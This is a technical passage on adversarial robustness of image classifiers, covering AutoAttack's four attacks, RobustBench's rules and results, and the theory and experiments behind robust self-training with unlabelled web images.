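The first attack in AutoAttack is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps from one start. APGD adjusts its own step size, starting at 2ε, or 16 colour levels, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range. It checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the last check. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of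 PGD on 43 networks, and APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of them. AutoAttack keeps the cross-entropy loss because it is widely used and worked best against networks with random components.

AutoAttack then runs APGD with a different loss, the targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

The numerator is the same margin that MultiTargeted reduces. In the denominator, z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Suppose the network scores frog 6, cat 4, dog 2 and deer 0, with every other class lower, and the target is cat. The DLR is −(6 − 4) / (6 − 1) = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/500, which is also −0.4, so large scores can't hide the gradient in the way described above. The attack makes one run for each of the nine wrong classes.

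The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's prediction, whereas APGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed size limit. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as if it were flat, moves the image towards it, and repeats from the new position. If the smallest change it finds is within ε, the network is not robust on that image. FAB uses the gradients of the network's raw scores and can work on some networks with masked gradients.

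Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that move the network's scores closer to a mistake. It can query the network up to 5,000 times per image. On most CIFAR-10 networks it is the weakest of the four attacks, but it can succeed where gradients are useless.

Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks show why they combined the attacks. One network has vanishing gradients, and another uses "k-winners-take-all" layers, which keep only the largest values and set the rest to zero.

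| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Vanishing gradients | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all network, so accuracy under FAB equalled the clean accuracy of 79.28%. On the network from Carmon and colleagues, targeted APGD found nearly all the adversarial examples. Of 10,000 images, the other three attacks together broke only one more.

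### A ten-image example

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly before any attack and after each of the four attacks. To save time, AutoAttack runs the attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the network has classified correctly so far. For example, if the network misclassifies one image in a ten-image test set before any attack, its clean accuracy is 90% and the first attack runs only on the other nine.

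| Attack | Images it can break | Robust accuracy if run alone | Images left when its turn comes | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 2, 3 | 70% | 2–10 | 2, 3 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 4–10 | 4, 5 |
| FAB | 2, 4, 6 | 60% | 6–10 | 6 |
| Square | 3 | 80% | 7–10 | none |

All four attacks fail on images 7 to 10, so robust accuracy is 40%. This is lower than any single attack's result because the attacks succeed on different images. Averaging the four results would give 65%, which doesn't measure the worst case.

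Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components, covering several datasets. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the exception, whose developers had tested it using PGD with 200 steps and 180 starts, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, below the 44.04% of the much older network from Mądry and colleagues.

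### Two networks that changed places

The choice of attack can change the ranking of two networks even when neither has a broken defence. Of two networks trained on web images in 2019, the one from Uesato and colleagues scored 63.65% against 20-step attacks and the one from Carmon and colleagues scored 63.1%. Under AutoAttack, the network from Carmon and colleagues leads by 3.5 points.

The two groups used similar but not identical settings for their 20-step attacks. Carmon and colleagues tried one attack with steps of 0.007 from a random start and another with steps of 0.003 from the unaltered image, and got 63.1% both times. Uesato and colleagues used a 20-step version of Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack. The difference in settings could therefore explain a lead of about half a point. Croce and Hein ran the same attacks on both networks, so their results are better evidence.

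| Attack | Uesato and colleagues | Carmon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, each group's own settings | 63.65% | 63.1% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, untargeted | 60.17% | 61.74% |
| APGD, DLR, untargeted | 62.03% | 60.64% |
| APGD, DLR, targeted | 56.27% | 59.54% |
| AutoAttack | 56.03% | 59.53% |

With the untargeted DLR loss, the network from Uesato and colleagues is ahead of the other network by 1.4 points. The targeted version lowers its robust accuracy by 5.8 points and the other network's by only 1.1, which reverses the order. This may be because Uesato and colleagues trained against an untargeted attack on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The untargeted DLR loss is a rescaled version of that margin, so their network may have become especially good at resisting this kind of attack.

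The headline figures in the two papers exaggerate the gap between their models because Uesato and colleagues used a stricter attack. Carmon and colleagues reported 62.5% robust accuracy after tuning PGD, while Uesato and colleagues reported 56.30% after running MultiTargeted. Nearly half of this six-point gap comes from the difference in attacks. The figure from Carmon and colleagues was almost three points above the AutoAttack result for their model, while the figure from Uesato and colleagues was only 0.27 points above theirs. The networks also differ in size. RobustBench lists the one from Uesato and colleagues as a WRN-28-10, but its clean accuracy of 86.46% matches the much deeper WRN-106-8 in their paper.

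### RobustBench's rules and columns

AutoAttack is reliable only for networks that give its attacks a fair chance. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of network from RobustBench:

- networks whose gradients with respect to the image are generally zero, for example because they round colour values first;
- networks with a random component, which may give different answers to the same image;
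- networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or expensive.

They argue that such designs often make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. They accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them if a reliable standard test for these networks becomes available.

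A new RobustBench entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack on it themselves. They can temporarily list a network without a copy if its developers have run AutoAttack, but they mark the result as unverified.

For each entry, the RobustBench leaderboard lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the "best known" robust accuracy, a warning if AutoAttack may be unreliable, the use of extra data, the architecture and the place of publication. The warning appears when Square Attack, which uses random search, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 test images) after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Random search should rarely find many adversarial examples that those attacks missed, so a larger drop suggests gradient masking.

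The k-winners-take-all network prompted this rule. Its developers had reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of that drop. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

RobustBench ranks defences by its "best known" column, which gives the lowest robust accuracy from any accepted evaluation. The column is needed because a fixed test encourages defences that pass it without being robust to other attacks. An evaluator builds an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how that defence works. This takes time and can't be standardised, so RobustBench uses adaptive attacks to complement AutoAttack and invites outside researchers to submit them.

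Three entries show how much the column can matter. Each adds a component to an existing adversarially trained network:

| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

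The neural-ODE block solves a differential equation designed to settle at stable points, so slightly different inputs should reach the same point. Evaluators bypassed it by creating adversarial examples on the original network and testing them on the new one. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Evaluators attacked it with APGD, using a smooth approximation of the MeanSparse operation when computing gradients.

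In all three cases, the network with the component appeared more robust than the original network under AutoAttack alone, but was less robust than the original under the better attack. RobustBench flags the neural-ODE entry as potentially unreliable but not the two MeanSparse entries, so some overestimates carry no warning.

### Newer attacks

Stronger attacks lower the scores of plain adversarially trained networks much less. Eleven of the CIFAR-10 entries were also evaluated with MultiTargeted added to AutoAttack, which lowered their scores by 0.01 to 0.13 points, or 1 to 13 images. Only five of the 99 entries have a gap of more than 0.13 points between the AutoAttack and "best known" columns: the three in the table above, the k-winners-take-all network and an ensemble of two networks. For most of the others the two columns agree, though in many cases this may be only because nobody has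 submitted a stronger attack.

The MALT attack improves the choice of target classes. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes that the network scores highest, but a class with a lower score can be easier to reach. MALT ranks classes by how easy they should be to reach, assuming that the network is almost linear over the distances at which adversarial examples lie. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that it beats AutoAttack on several robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and runs more than five times faster. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, and AutoAttack already targets all of them, so a better ranking should mainly save time there and is unlikely to lower measured robust accuracy by much.

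Croce and colleagues said in their paper that they would replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently beat it with similar compute. That hasn't happened, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. AutoAttack's scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, but stronger attacks lower them only slightly, so a gap of several points between two plain adversarially trained networks is unlikely to be an artifact of the test.

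### Is AutoAttack a good guide to security?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue that the test measures the wrong thing, because AutoAttack's changes to images at ε = 8/255 are so strong that a simple detector could stop them in practice. They also doubt that results on 32-by-32-pixel images carry over to larger ones.

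Their detector breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform, then uses a standard classifier to decide whether someone has altered it. They attacked a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training, and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped detection. In one version of the test, where the detector saw only the images, the success rates were:

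| Attack | Fools the network | Fools the network undetected |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 42.67% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% |

AutoAttack is no easier to detect than PGD. The main difference in detectability is between attacks that may use the whole ℓ∞ limit and attacks that look for the smallest successful change, such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. A tiny change is enough against a network without adversarial training. Those attacks would need larger changes against an adversarially trained network, which might make them easier to detect, but Lorenz and colleagues didn't test one. Their attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector, although an attacker with full knowledge of the system would presumably try to.

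The point about image size matters more to anyone who wants to draw practical conclusions from CIFAR-10. On larger versions of two other datasets, PGD and AutoAttack became easier to detect, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner stayed about as hard to detect.

RobustBench doesn't present its scores as a measure of practical security. Like Carlini and colleagues, it treats robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement. It defends studying this robustness partly because robust networks have been useful for other purposes, such as transfer learning and interpretability. Croce and colleagues also found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate on altered or newly collected versions of the dataset, both with and without adversarial attacks. This is some evidence that the scores reflect more than the 10,000 test images, but it doesn't address the question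 of larger images.

AutoAttack is also of little use for comparing networks without adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of many qualities of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all such networks to below 10% accuracy. The study therefore used PGD and a single-step attack for its main comparison, and reported AutoAttack results separately because they are important in robustness research.

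## Why robustness needs more data, and why labels may not be what is missing

The wide gap in robust accuracy between training and test images suggests that 50,000 images may be too few to learn robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tested this by training networks on random subsets of several datasets in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The networks needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, a set of over 600,000 pictures of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

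They also studied the question in a mathematical model simple enough for them to prove how many examples a classifier needs. A year later, Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. independently used the same model to prove that almost none of the extra examples need labels.

### A model with two classes

Each example in the model has d features and belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability. Its features are

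x = y · μ + noise

where μ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner doesn't know. The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, and independent for each feature. The examples therefore form two round clouds, one centred on μ and the other on −μ. An attacker may change every feature by up to ε.

Carmon and colleagues set ‖μ‖² = d, so that the entries of μ have a typical size of 1, and σ² = √(n₀ · d), where n₀ is roughly the number of labelled examples a learner needs for useful clean accuracy. For example, take n₀ = 10, d = 10,000,000 and ε = 0.5, and let every entry of μ be +1 or −1. Then σ is 100, so a single feature is almost useless for telling the classes apart, and a classifier must combine a great many.

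A linear classifier gives each feature a weight θᵢ and answers with the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx. It is correct when the score y · θᵀx is positive. This score is normally distributed with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖₂, so

clean error = Q( θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖₂) )

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For example, Q(0) is 50%, Q(1) is about 16% and Q(3) is about 0.1%.

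As in the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker does best by moving every feature by ε in the harmful direction. This lowers the score by ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Therefore

robust error = Q( (θᵀμ − ε‖θ‖₁) / (σ‖θ‖₂) ).

The best possible weights are the entries of μ. With these weights, the average score in the illustration is 31.6 standard deviations above zero, and an attack lowers it only to 15.8, so the error is practically zero with or without the attack. A robust classifier exists, and the learner's problem is to estimate μ well enough from noisy examples.

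### The gap between clean and robust accuracy

A simple estimate of μ is the average of yᵢxᵢ over n labelled examples. Each weight then equals the true value, +1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n. The two formulas give these errors for the illustration:

| Labelled examples | Noise in each weight | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.6 | 16% | about 100% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | about 0% | 99.9% |
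| 2,500 | 2.0 | about 0% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | about 0% | about 0% |

With ten training examples, the weights are nearly all noise. On an unaltered input the noise largely cancels out, and the score averages 10 million with a standard deviation of 10 million, which is enough for 84% accuracy. An attacker can lower the score by about 126 million by exploiting the noise in every weight at once. With 1,000 training examples, the classifier is almost perfect on unaltered inputs but still almost always wrong under attack.

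For this averaging method, Carmon and colleagues proved that n₀ labelled examples give an expected clean error of at most one third, and that

4 · n₀ · ε² · √(d/n₀)

labelled examples give an expected robust error of at most 0.1%. In the illustration, √(d/n₀) is 1,000, so the second number is 4 × 10 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 10,000.

Could a cleverer method manage with far fewer? Schmidt and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every learning algorithm, including those that produce non-linear classifiers. In the notation of Carmon and colleagues, robust error stays at essentially 50% or more when the number of examples is at most

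n₀ · ε² · √(d/n₀) / (8 · ln d).

The proof uses an attack that works against any learner. Suppose μ was drawn at random, and let m be the best possible estimate of it from the training examples. As far as the learner can tell, new examples of class +1 are centred on m and those of class −1 on −m. The attacker subtracts m from each example of class +1 and adds m to each example of class −1. The two distributions are then identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

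The attack is allowed as long as no entry of m is larger than ε. With few examples, the best estimate stays close to zero, so this condition holds. In the illustration, with 19 examples, a typical entry of m is about 0.04 and the largest of the ten million is about 0.24, well below the limit of 0.5.

Nineteen is also roughly the number of examples at which the formula stops ruling out success, far below the 10,000 that suffice. The constants in both limits are loose. Averaging already works fairly well with 2,500 examples, and the formula for the proved lower limit divides by 8 · ln d, or about 129. The theorems of Carmon and colleagues also require ε² · √(d/n₀), which is 250 here, to exceed an unspecified constant. The numbers therefore illustrate how the requirements grow and are not a forecast for any real dataset.

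### Why self-training works despite wrong labels

Ten labelled examples are far too few for robustness, but they produce a classifier that is right 84% of the time on unaltered inputs. Carmon and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Average the n₀ labelled examples to get a first classifier.
2. Use it to give every unlabelled example a pseudo-label.
3. Average the pseudo-labelled examples to get the final classifier.

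They proved that this procedure, called self-training, reaches the same robust error of 0.1% with n₀ labelled examples and

288 · n₀ · ε² · √(d/n₀)

unlabelled ones. In the illustration, 10 labelled and 720,000 unlabelled examples take the place of 10,000 labelled ones. The total is 72 times larger, but that factor is constant, while the number of labels saved grows with d.

Each example adds noise to the average, plus μ if its label is correct or −μ if it is wrong. If 84 of every 100 pseudo-labels are correct, the 16 errors cancel 16 of the correct ones, leaving 68% of the signal. This shrinks the estimate of μ but doesn't change its direction, and a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of σ/√ñ per feature for ñ unlabelled examples, so with enough of them the estimate points almost exactly along μ.

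Each pseudo-label depends on the noise in its example, because the first classifier computes the label from the noisy example. Carmon and colleagues deal with this dependence by noting that the classifier uses only the example's component along the direction of its weights. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise is unrelated to the pseudo-label and averages out as usual.

By the same reasoning, if the first classifier has error rate e, a fraction 1 − 2e of the signal survives, and each pseudo-labelled example is worth about (1 − 2e)² correctly labelled ones. In the illustration this value is 0.47, so roughly 21,500 unlabelled examples would be as useful as 10,000 labelled ones. The theorem's figure is 720,000 because its proof guarantees only one sixth of the signal, which multiplies the number of examples by 6² = 36, and bounds the noise loosely, which doubles it.

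Uesato and colleagues proved a similar theorem that needs only one labelled example. They assume less noise, with σ at most d^(1/4)/32, so one example is enough to train a classifier with over 99% clean accuracy. For ε up to 1/4 (and not extremely small), 256 · ε² · √d unlabelled examples then reduce robust error to 1%. The constants 256 and 288 are not directly comparable because they apply to different noise levels and error targets.

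The two proofs also differ in how accurate the pseudo-labels must be and which classifiers can produce them. Uesato and colleagues allow for the worst possible relation between labels and noise, so their proof covers pseudo-labels from any classifier that is more than 99% accurate. The proof by Carmon and colleagues allows an error rate of one third, but only for their particular linear classifier.

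### When some of the unlabelled data is irrelevant

Images collected from the web will include many that belong to none of the classes. Carmon and colleagues model this by letting only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples carry the signal μ, while the rest are pure noise. Self-training still works, but the total number of unlabelled examples it needs becomes

288 · n₀ · ε² · √(d/n₀) / α².

Irrelevant examples add nothing to the signal in the average, which shrinks to a fraction α of its former size, but they contribute as much noise as the others. Since the noise falls only with the square root of the number of examples, making up for a signal half as strong takes four times as many. The number of relevant examples among them has to double:

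| Relevant fraction α | Unlabelled examples in total | Relevant ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| 1/2 | 2,880,000 | 1,440,000 |
| 1/10 | 72,000,000 | 7,200,000 |

Carmon and colleagues also proved that, for some choices of μ, self-training fails if the total is smaller than a constant multiple of ε² · √(n₀ · d) / α². The 1/α² growth is therefore a real property of this procedure, but it need not apply to a method that discards irrelevant examples first. This is a reason to filter web images before training on them.

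### Why clean accuracy can improve too

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The model above doesn't explain why, because any weights that are accurate enough under attack are also accurate without one. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives a different example, in which the drop in accuracy comes from having too little data.

In their example, the input is a position on a line and the correct output is that position rounded to the nearest whole number. An attacker may shift the input slightly, which never changes the correct output. Nearly all the data lies exactly on whole numbers, so the straight line "output equals input" has very low clean error, and ordinary training finds it from a few examples. A robust predictor has to be flat around each whole number and rise in between, like a staircase. With few examples, adversarial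 training gets the steps right where it has data but extrapolates badly to the others. Once the training set covers every step, adversarial training has lower clean error than ordinary training.

Unlabelled positions fill in the missing steps. The straight line gives nearly correct outputs for them, and adversarial training on these outputs learns the whole staircase. In simulations, 1,000 unlabelled points removed most of the drop in clean performance. Faulty optimisation can't explain the drop, because the problem is convex and an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor solution. The drop does depend on robust predictors being more complicated than ordinary ones. When Raghunathan and colleagues flattened the staircase so that the correct output was the same everywhere, adversarial training reduced clean error.

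Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, later proved a general version for linear regression without noise in the outputs. Their method considers only linear predictors that fit the labelled data and whose outputs stay the same under the allowed perturbations. It selects the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of an ordinary predictor. The true predictor meets both conditions, so moving from the ordinary predictor to the closest one that meets them can't increase clean error. The selected predictor's robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data.

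Some evidence suggests that CIFAR-10 behaves the same way. In the 2019 experiments, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. Those experiments used attack limits of only 1/255 to 4/255, and the prediction that more data would close the gap entirely was an extrapolation.

Recent theory suggests that more data will not always be enough. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new two-class task from examples in their input. The classes are again Gaussian clouds, but the noise may differ between features, and the attacker's changes to the input are limited in ℓ2 norm. Robust prediction again needs more examples than ordinary prediction, and adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even with infinite data.

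This conflict comes from how the two classifiers weight features. With independent noise, the best ordinary weight for a feature is its mean divided by its variance. The best robust weight is the mean divided by the sum of the variance and a constant τ, which grows with the attacker's limit. Suppose two features have equal means and variances of 0.01 and 1. The ordinary classifier weights them 100 to 1, and with τ = 1 the robust one weights them about 2 to 1. The robust classifier relies less on the low-variance feature because an attacker can easily overwrite it, and this lowers clean accuracy however much data there is. If all the variances are equal, as in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the two sets of weights point in the same direction and there is no conflict.

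### How far the theory reaches

In the model, averaging becomes robust with enough data, even though it involves no adversarial training. But on CIFAR-10, additional web images gave no robustness without adversarial training. The theorems thus explain why a method already suited to robustness might need more data, but not why networks need adversarial training.

The size of the gap doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10 either. The factor ε² · √(d/n₀) is large only when there are vastly more features than examples. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values, even n₀ = 1 and ε = 0.5 would give a factor of only 14. The 8/255 limit can't be put into the formula directly, because ε in the model is relative to class means of typical size 1. The model's two classes are also so well separated that near-perfect robustness is possible, whereas the best CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify more than a quarter of test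 images under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues also showed that the number of extra examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In their second model, every feature is either +1 or −1, and the class makes one value slightly more likely than the other. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single labelled example is then enough for both clean and robust accuracy. Adding a similar thresholding layer to networks helped greatly on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

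Carmon and colleagues ended by asking whether unlabelled data can always close the gap. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) gave a partial answer that holds for any data distribution and any set of allowed changes. Its method follows the same outline. It learns an ordinary classifier from the labelled data, uses it to label the rest, then trains for robustness. If the family of classifiers contains a perfectly robust one, the method needs about as many unlabelled examples as a fully supervised method would need labelled ones, but the number of labels it needs can be arbitrarily smaller. For one family, supervised learning needs at least on the order of n labels, where n can be as large as one likes, while a fixed number is enough with unlabelled data.

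The guarantee is weaker if even the best classifier in the family makes errors under attack, as seems likely for CIFAR-10. If that classifier's robust error is 10%, the guarantee with few labels is an error of at most about 30%. Attias and colleagues proved that no method with so few labels can guarantee less than about 15%, and that matching the best classifier takes at least as many labels as the known lower bound for supervised learning. On this account, unlabelled data can replace most labels when a nearly perfect robust classifier exists, but labels still matter otherwise.

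All these guarantees for unlabelled data also assume new, independent examples from the right distribution, although Carmon and colleagues allow for some irrelevant ones. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use the Gaussian model to justify a training penalty, and restate the result that on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap. But they use altered copies of the labelled images instead of unlabelled ones because, they note, researchers conventionally compare adversarial training methods without additional data. A copy shares most of its peculiarities with the original, so averaging over copies can't remove noise the way the theorems require.

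## Training on pseudo-labelled web images

In 2019, Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. each based a training method for CIFAR-10 on their theorem about unlabelled data. Both groups used an ordinary classifier to label photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, then adversarially trained a second network on both CIFAR-10 and the newly labelled photographs.

### Robust self-training, step by step

Carmon and colleagues call their method robust self-training. They used a WRN-28-10 both to label the images and as the final robust network, and worked in three steps:

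1. They trained the first network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in the ordinary way, without attacks. It reached a clean accuracy of 96.0%.
2. They ran this network on 500,000 web images, which another classifier had selected, and recorded its answer for each image as the pseudo-label.
3. They trained a new network on both sets of images with the TRADES loss, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were correct.

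The pseudo-labels stay fixed throughout the third step. Written as a formula, the final network minimises

Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ) + w · Σⱼ L(x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ)

where L is the TRADES loss, the first sum runs over CIFAR-10 and the second over the web images with their pseudo-labels. The weight w is 0.1, so one web image counts a tenth as much as one CIFAR-10 image. Carmon and colleagues didn't multiply any loss by 0.1 to get this weight. They filled each batch of 256 with 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 web images. Over 39,000 updates, the network therefore saw about five million images of each kind, which comes to roughly 100 views of each CIFAR-10 image and 10 of each web image. The two sets have equal weight in total, but CIFAR-10's more reliable images have more weight individually.

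The pseudo-labels affect only the classification term of the TRADES loss, not the stability term, whose weight β is 6.

### Three variants of unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues started from a similar split of the loss into accuracy on unaltered images and stability under attack. They called their method unsupervised adversarial training and tried three versions of it. All three use plain adversarial training on the labelled images, and they differ in how they treat an unlabelled image x:

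| Method | Loss for an unlabelled image |
|---|---|
| Online targets | λ · max KL( f̄(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) |
| Fixed targets | max CE( f(x + δ), ŷ ) |
| Both | max CE( f(x + δ), ŷ ) + λ · max KL( f̄(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) |
| Robust self-training | CE( f(x), ŷ ) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) |

Here ŷ is a pseudo-label from an ordinary classifier, each maximum is over the allowed changes δ, and λ is 5. The bar in f̄(x) means that training treats the network's current prediction for the unaltered image as a constant. Online targets train the network to give the attacked image whatever prediction it gives the unaltered one, while fixed targets train it to predict the pseudo-label for the attacked image.

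The fixed-target version is robust self-training with plain adversarial training in place of TRADES. The combined version is even closer to Carmon and colleagues' method, since both losses contain a pseudo-label term and a stability term. The main remaining difference is that Uesato and colleagues apply the pseudo-label to the attacked image, while Carmon and colleagues apply it to the unaltered one. To save time, the combined version also uses a single attacked image for both terms.

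In their runs with web images, Uesato and colleagues also gave CIFAR-10 images and web images half the total weight each. They used batches of 512 CIFAR-10 images and 4,096 web images, but averaged the loss over each group separately. Their best networks used 200,000 web images, so one CIFAR-10 image counted as much as four web images.

### Headline results

Carmon and colleagues compared their network with the best published ones under several attacks at ε = 8/255. They had tuned one of these attacks, "Tuned PGD", against their own network.

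| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Tuned PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training, 500,000 web images | 89.7% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | 84.9% | 56.6% | 55.4% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet | 87.1% | 58.2% | 57.7% | – |
| Ordinary self-training, 500,000 web images | 96.4% | 0.3% | 0% | – |

Robust self-training raised both clean and robust accuracy, although in adversarial training a gain in one usually lowers the other. Its lead over TRADES vanishes under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but that attack was much weaker than tuned PGD against the TRADES network, so the network's 65.0% accuracy under it is a very loose upper bound on robust accuracy. In later AutoAttack evaluations, robust self-training kept most of its lead, with 59.53% robust accuracy compared with 53.08% for a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES.

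The best network from Uesato and colleagues scored 63.65% against the 20-step attack and 56.30% against MultiTargeted. TRADES scored 57.11% and 52.58% against the same attacks, though with a much shallower network.

Carmon and colleagues also measured certified accuracy, which a weak attack can't inflate. During training, they replaced the attack in the TRADES penalty with random noise. At test time, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The guarantee is statistical because the classifier estimates the majority from a sample. At ε = 2/255, adding web images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

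### Do the labels matter?

The theorems suggest that the additional images matter far more than their labels. To test this on CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000 training images for validation, kept the labels of 4,000 others and treated up to 32,000 more as unlabelled. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack:

| Training data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4,000 labelled images | 32.5% |
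| 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images | 54.1% |
| 36,000 labelled images | 55.5% |
| 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabelled web images | 48.6% |

Adding 32,000 images raised robust accuracy by 23.0 points with their true labels and by 21.6 points without labels. Using web images instead of CIFAR-10 images reduced the gain by another 5.5 points, about four times the reduction from removing the labels. These figures come from a weak attack that overstated the robustness of the paper's best web-image network by more than seven points. The absolute values are therefore probably too high, but the differences between them are more reliable.

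Reducing the number of labels eventually lowered robust accuracy, to 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000. Carmon and colleagues ran a similar test with their 500,000 web images and found that 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels were enough to match the robust accuracy of TRADES with all 50,000, while 2,000 labels came within about two points. The number of labels needed is slightly higher than these results suggest, because the classifier that selected the web images had used all of CIFAR-10's labels.

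SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, allows a cleaner comparison because its additional images come with true labels. It has a core training set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of about 531,000 easier ones. Carmon and colleagues trained one WRN-16-8 on the core set alone, one on both sets with true labels, and one on both sets with pseudo-labels for the extra set. They tested all three at ε = 4/255 with a 100-step PGD attack and ten random starts.

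| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Core set | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| Core set and extra images with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| Core set and extra images with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Adding pseudo-labelled images produced a gain of 10.7 points, compared with 11.1 points for true labels. The 0.4-point difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. However, only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when the labelling classifier is poor.

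Uesato and colleagues split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images into two halves and used the first only to train classifiers for labelling. From the second half they took 4,000 images with true labels and 16,000 with pseudo-labels, then trained with fixed targets. They introduced errors into the pseudo-labels in two ways.

To test random errors, a chosen share of the labels was changed to another class at random. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the error rate rose from 1% to 20%. With half the labels wrong, it had dropped by less than ten points and was still 8.0 points higher than that of the best method that didn't use the unlabelled images.

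Real classifiers make systematic errors, such as repeatedly mistaking a certain kind of cat for a dog, and a network trained on their labels can learn these errors. To produce such errors, Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of images used to train the labelling classifier from 20,000 to 500, which raised its error rate from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy stayed roughly flat up to an error rate of 23%. At 48%, the additional images still raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points.

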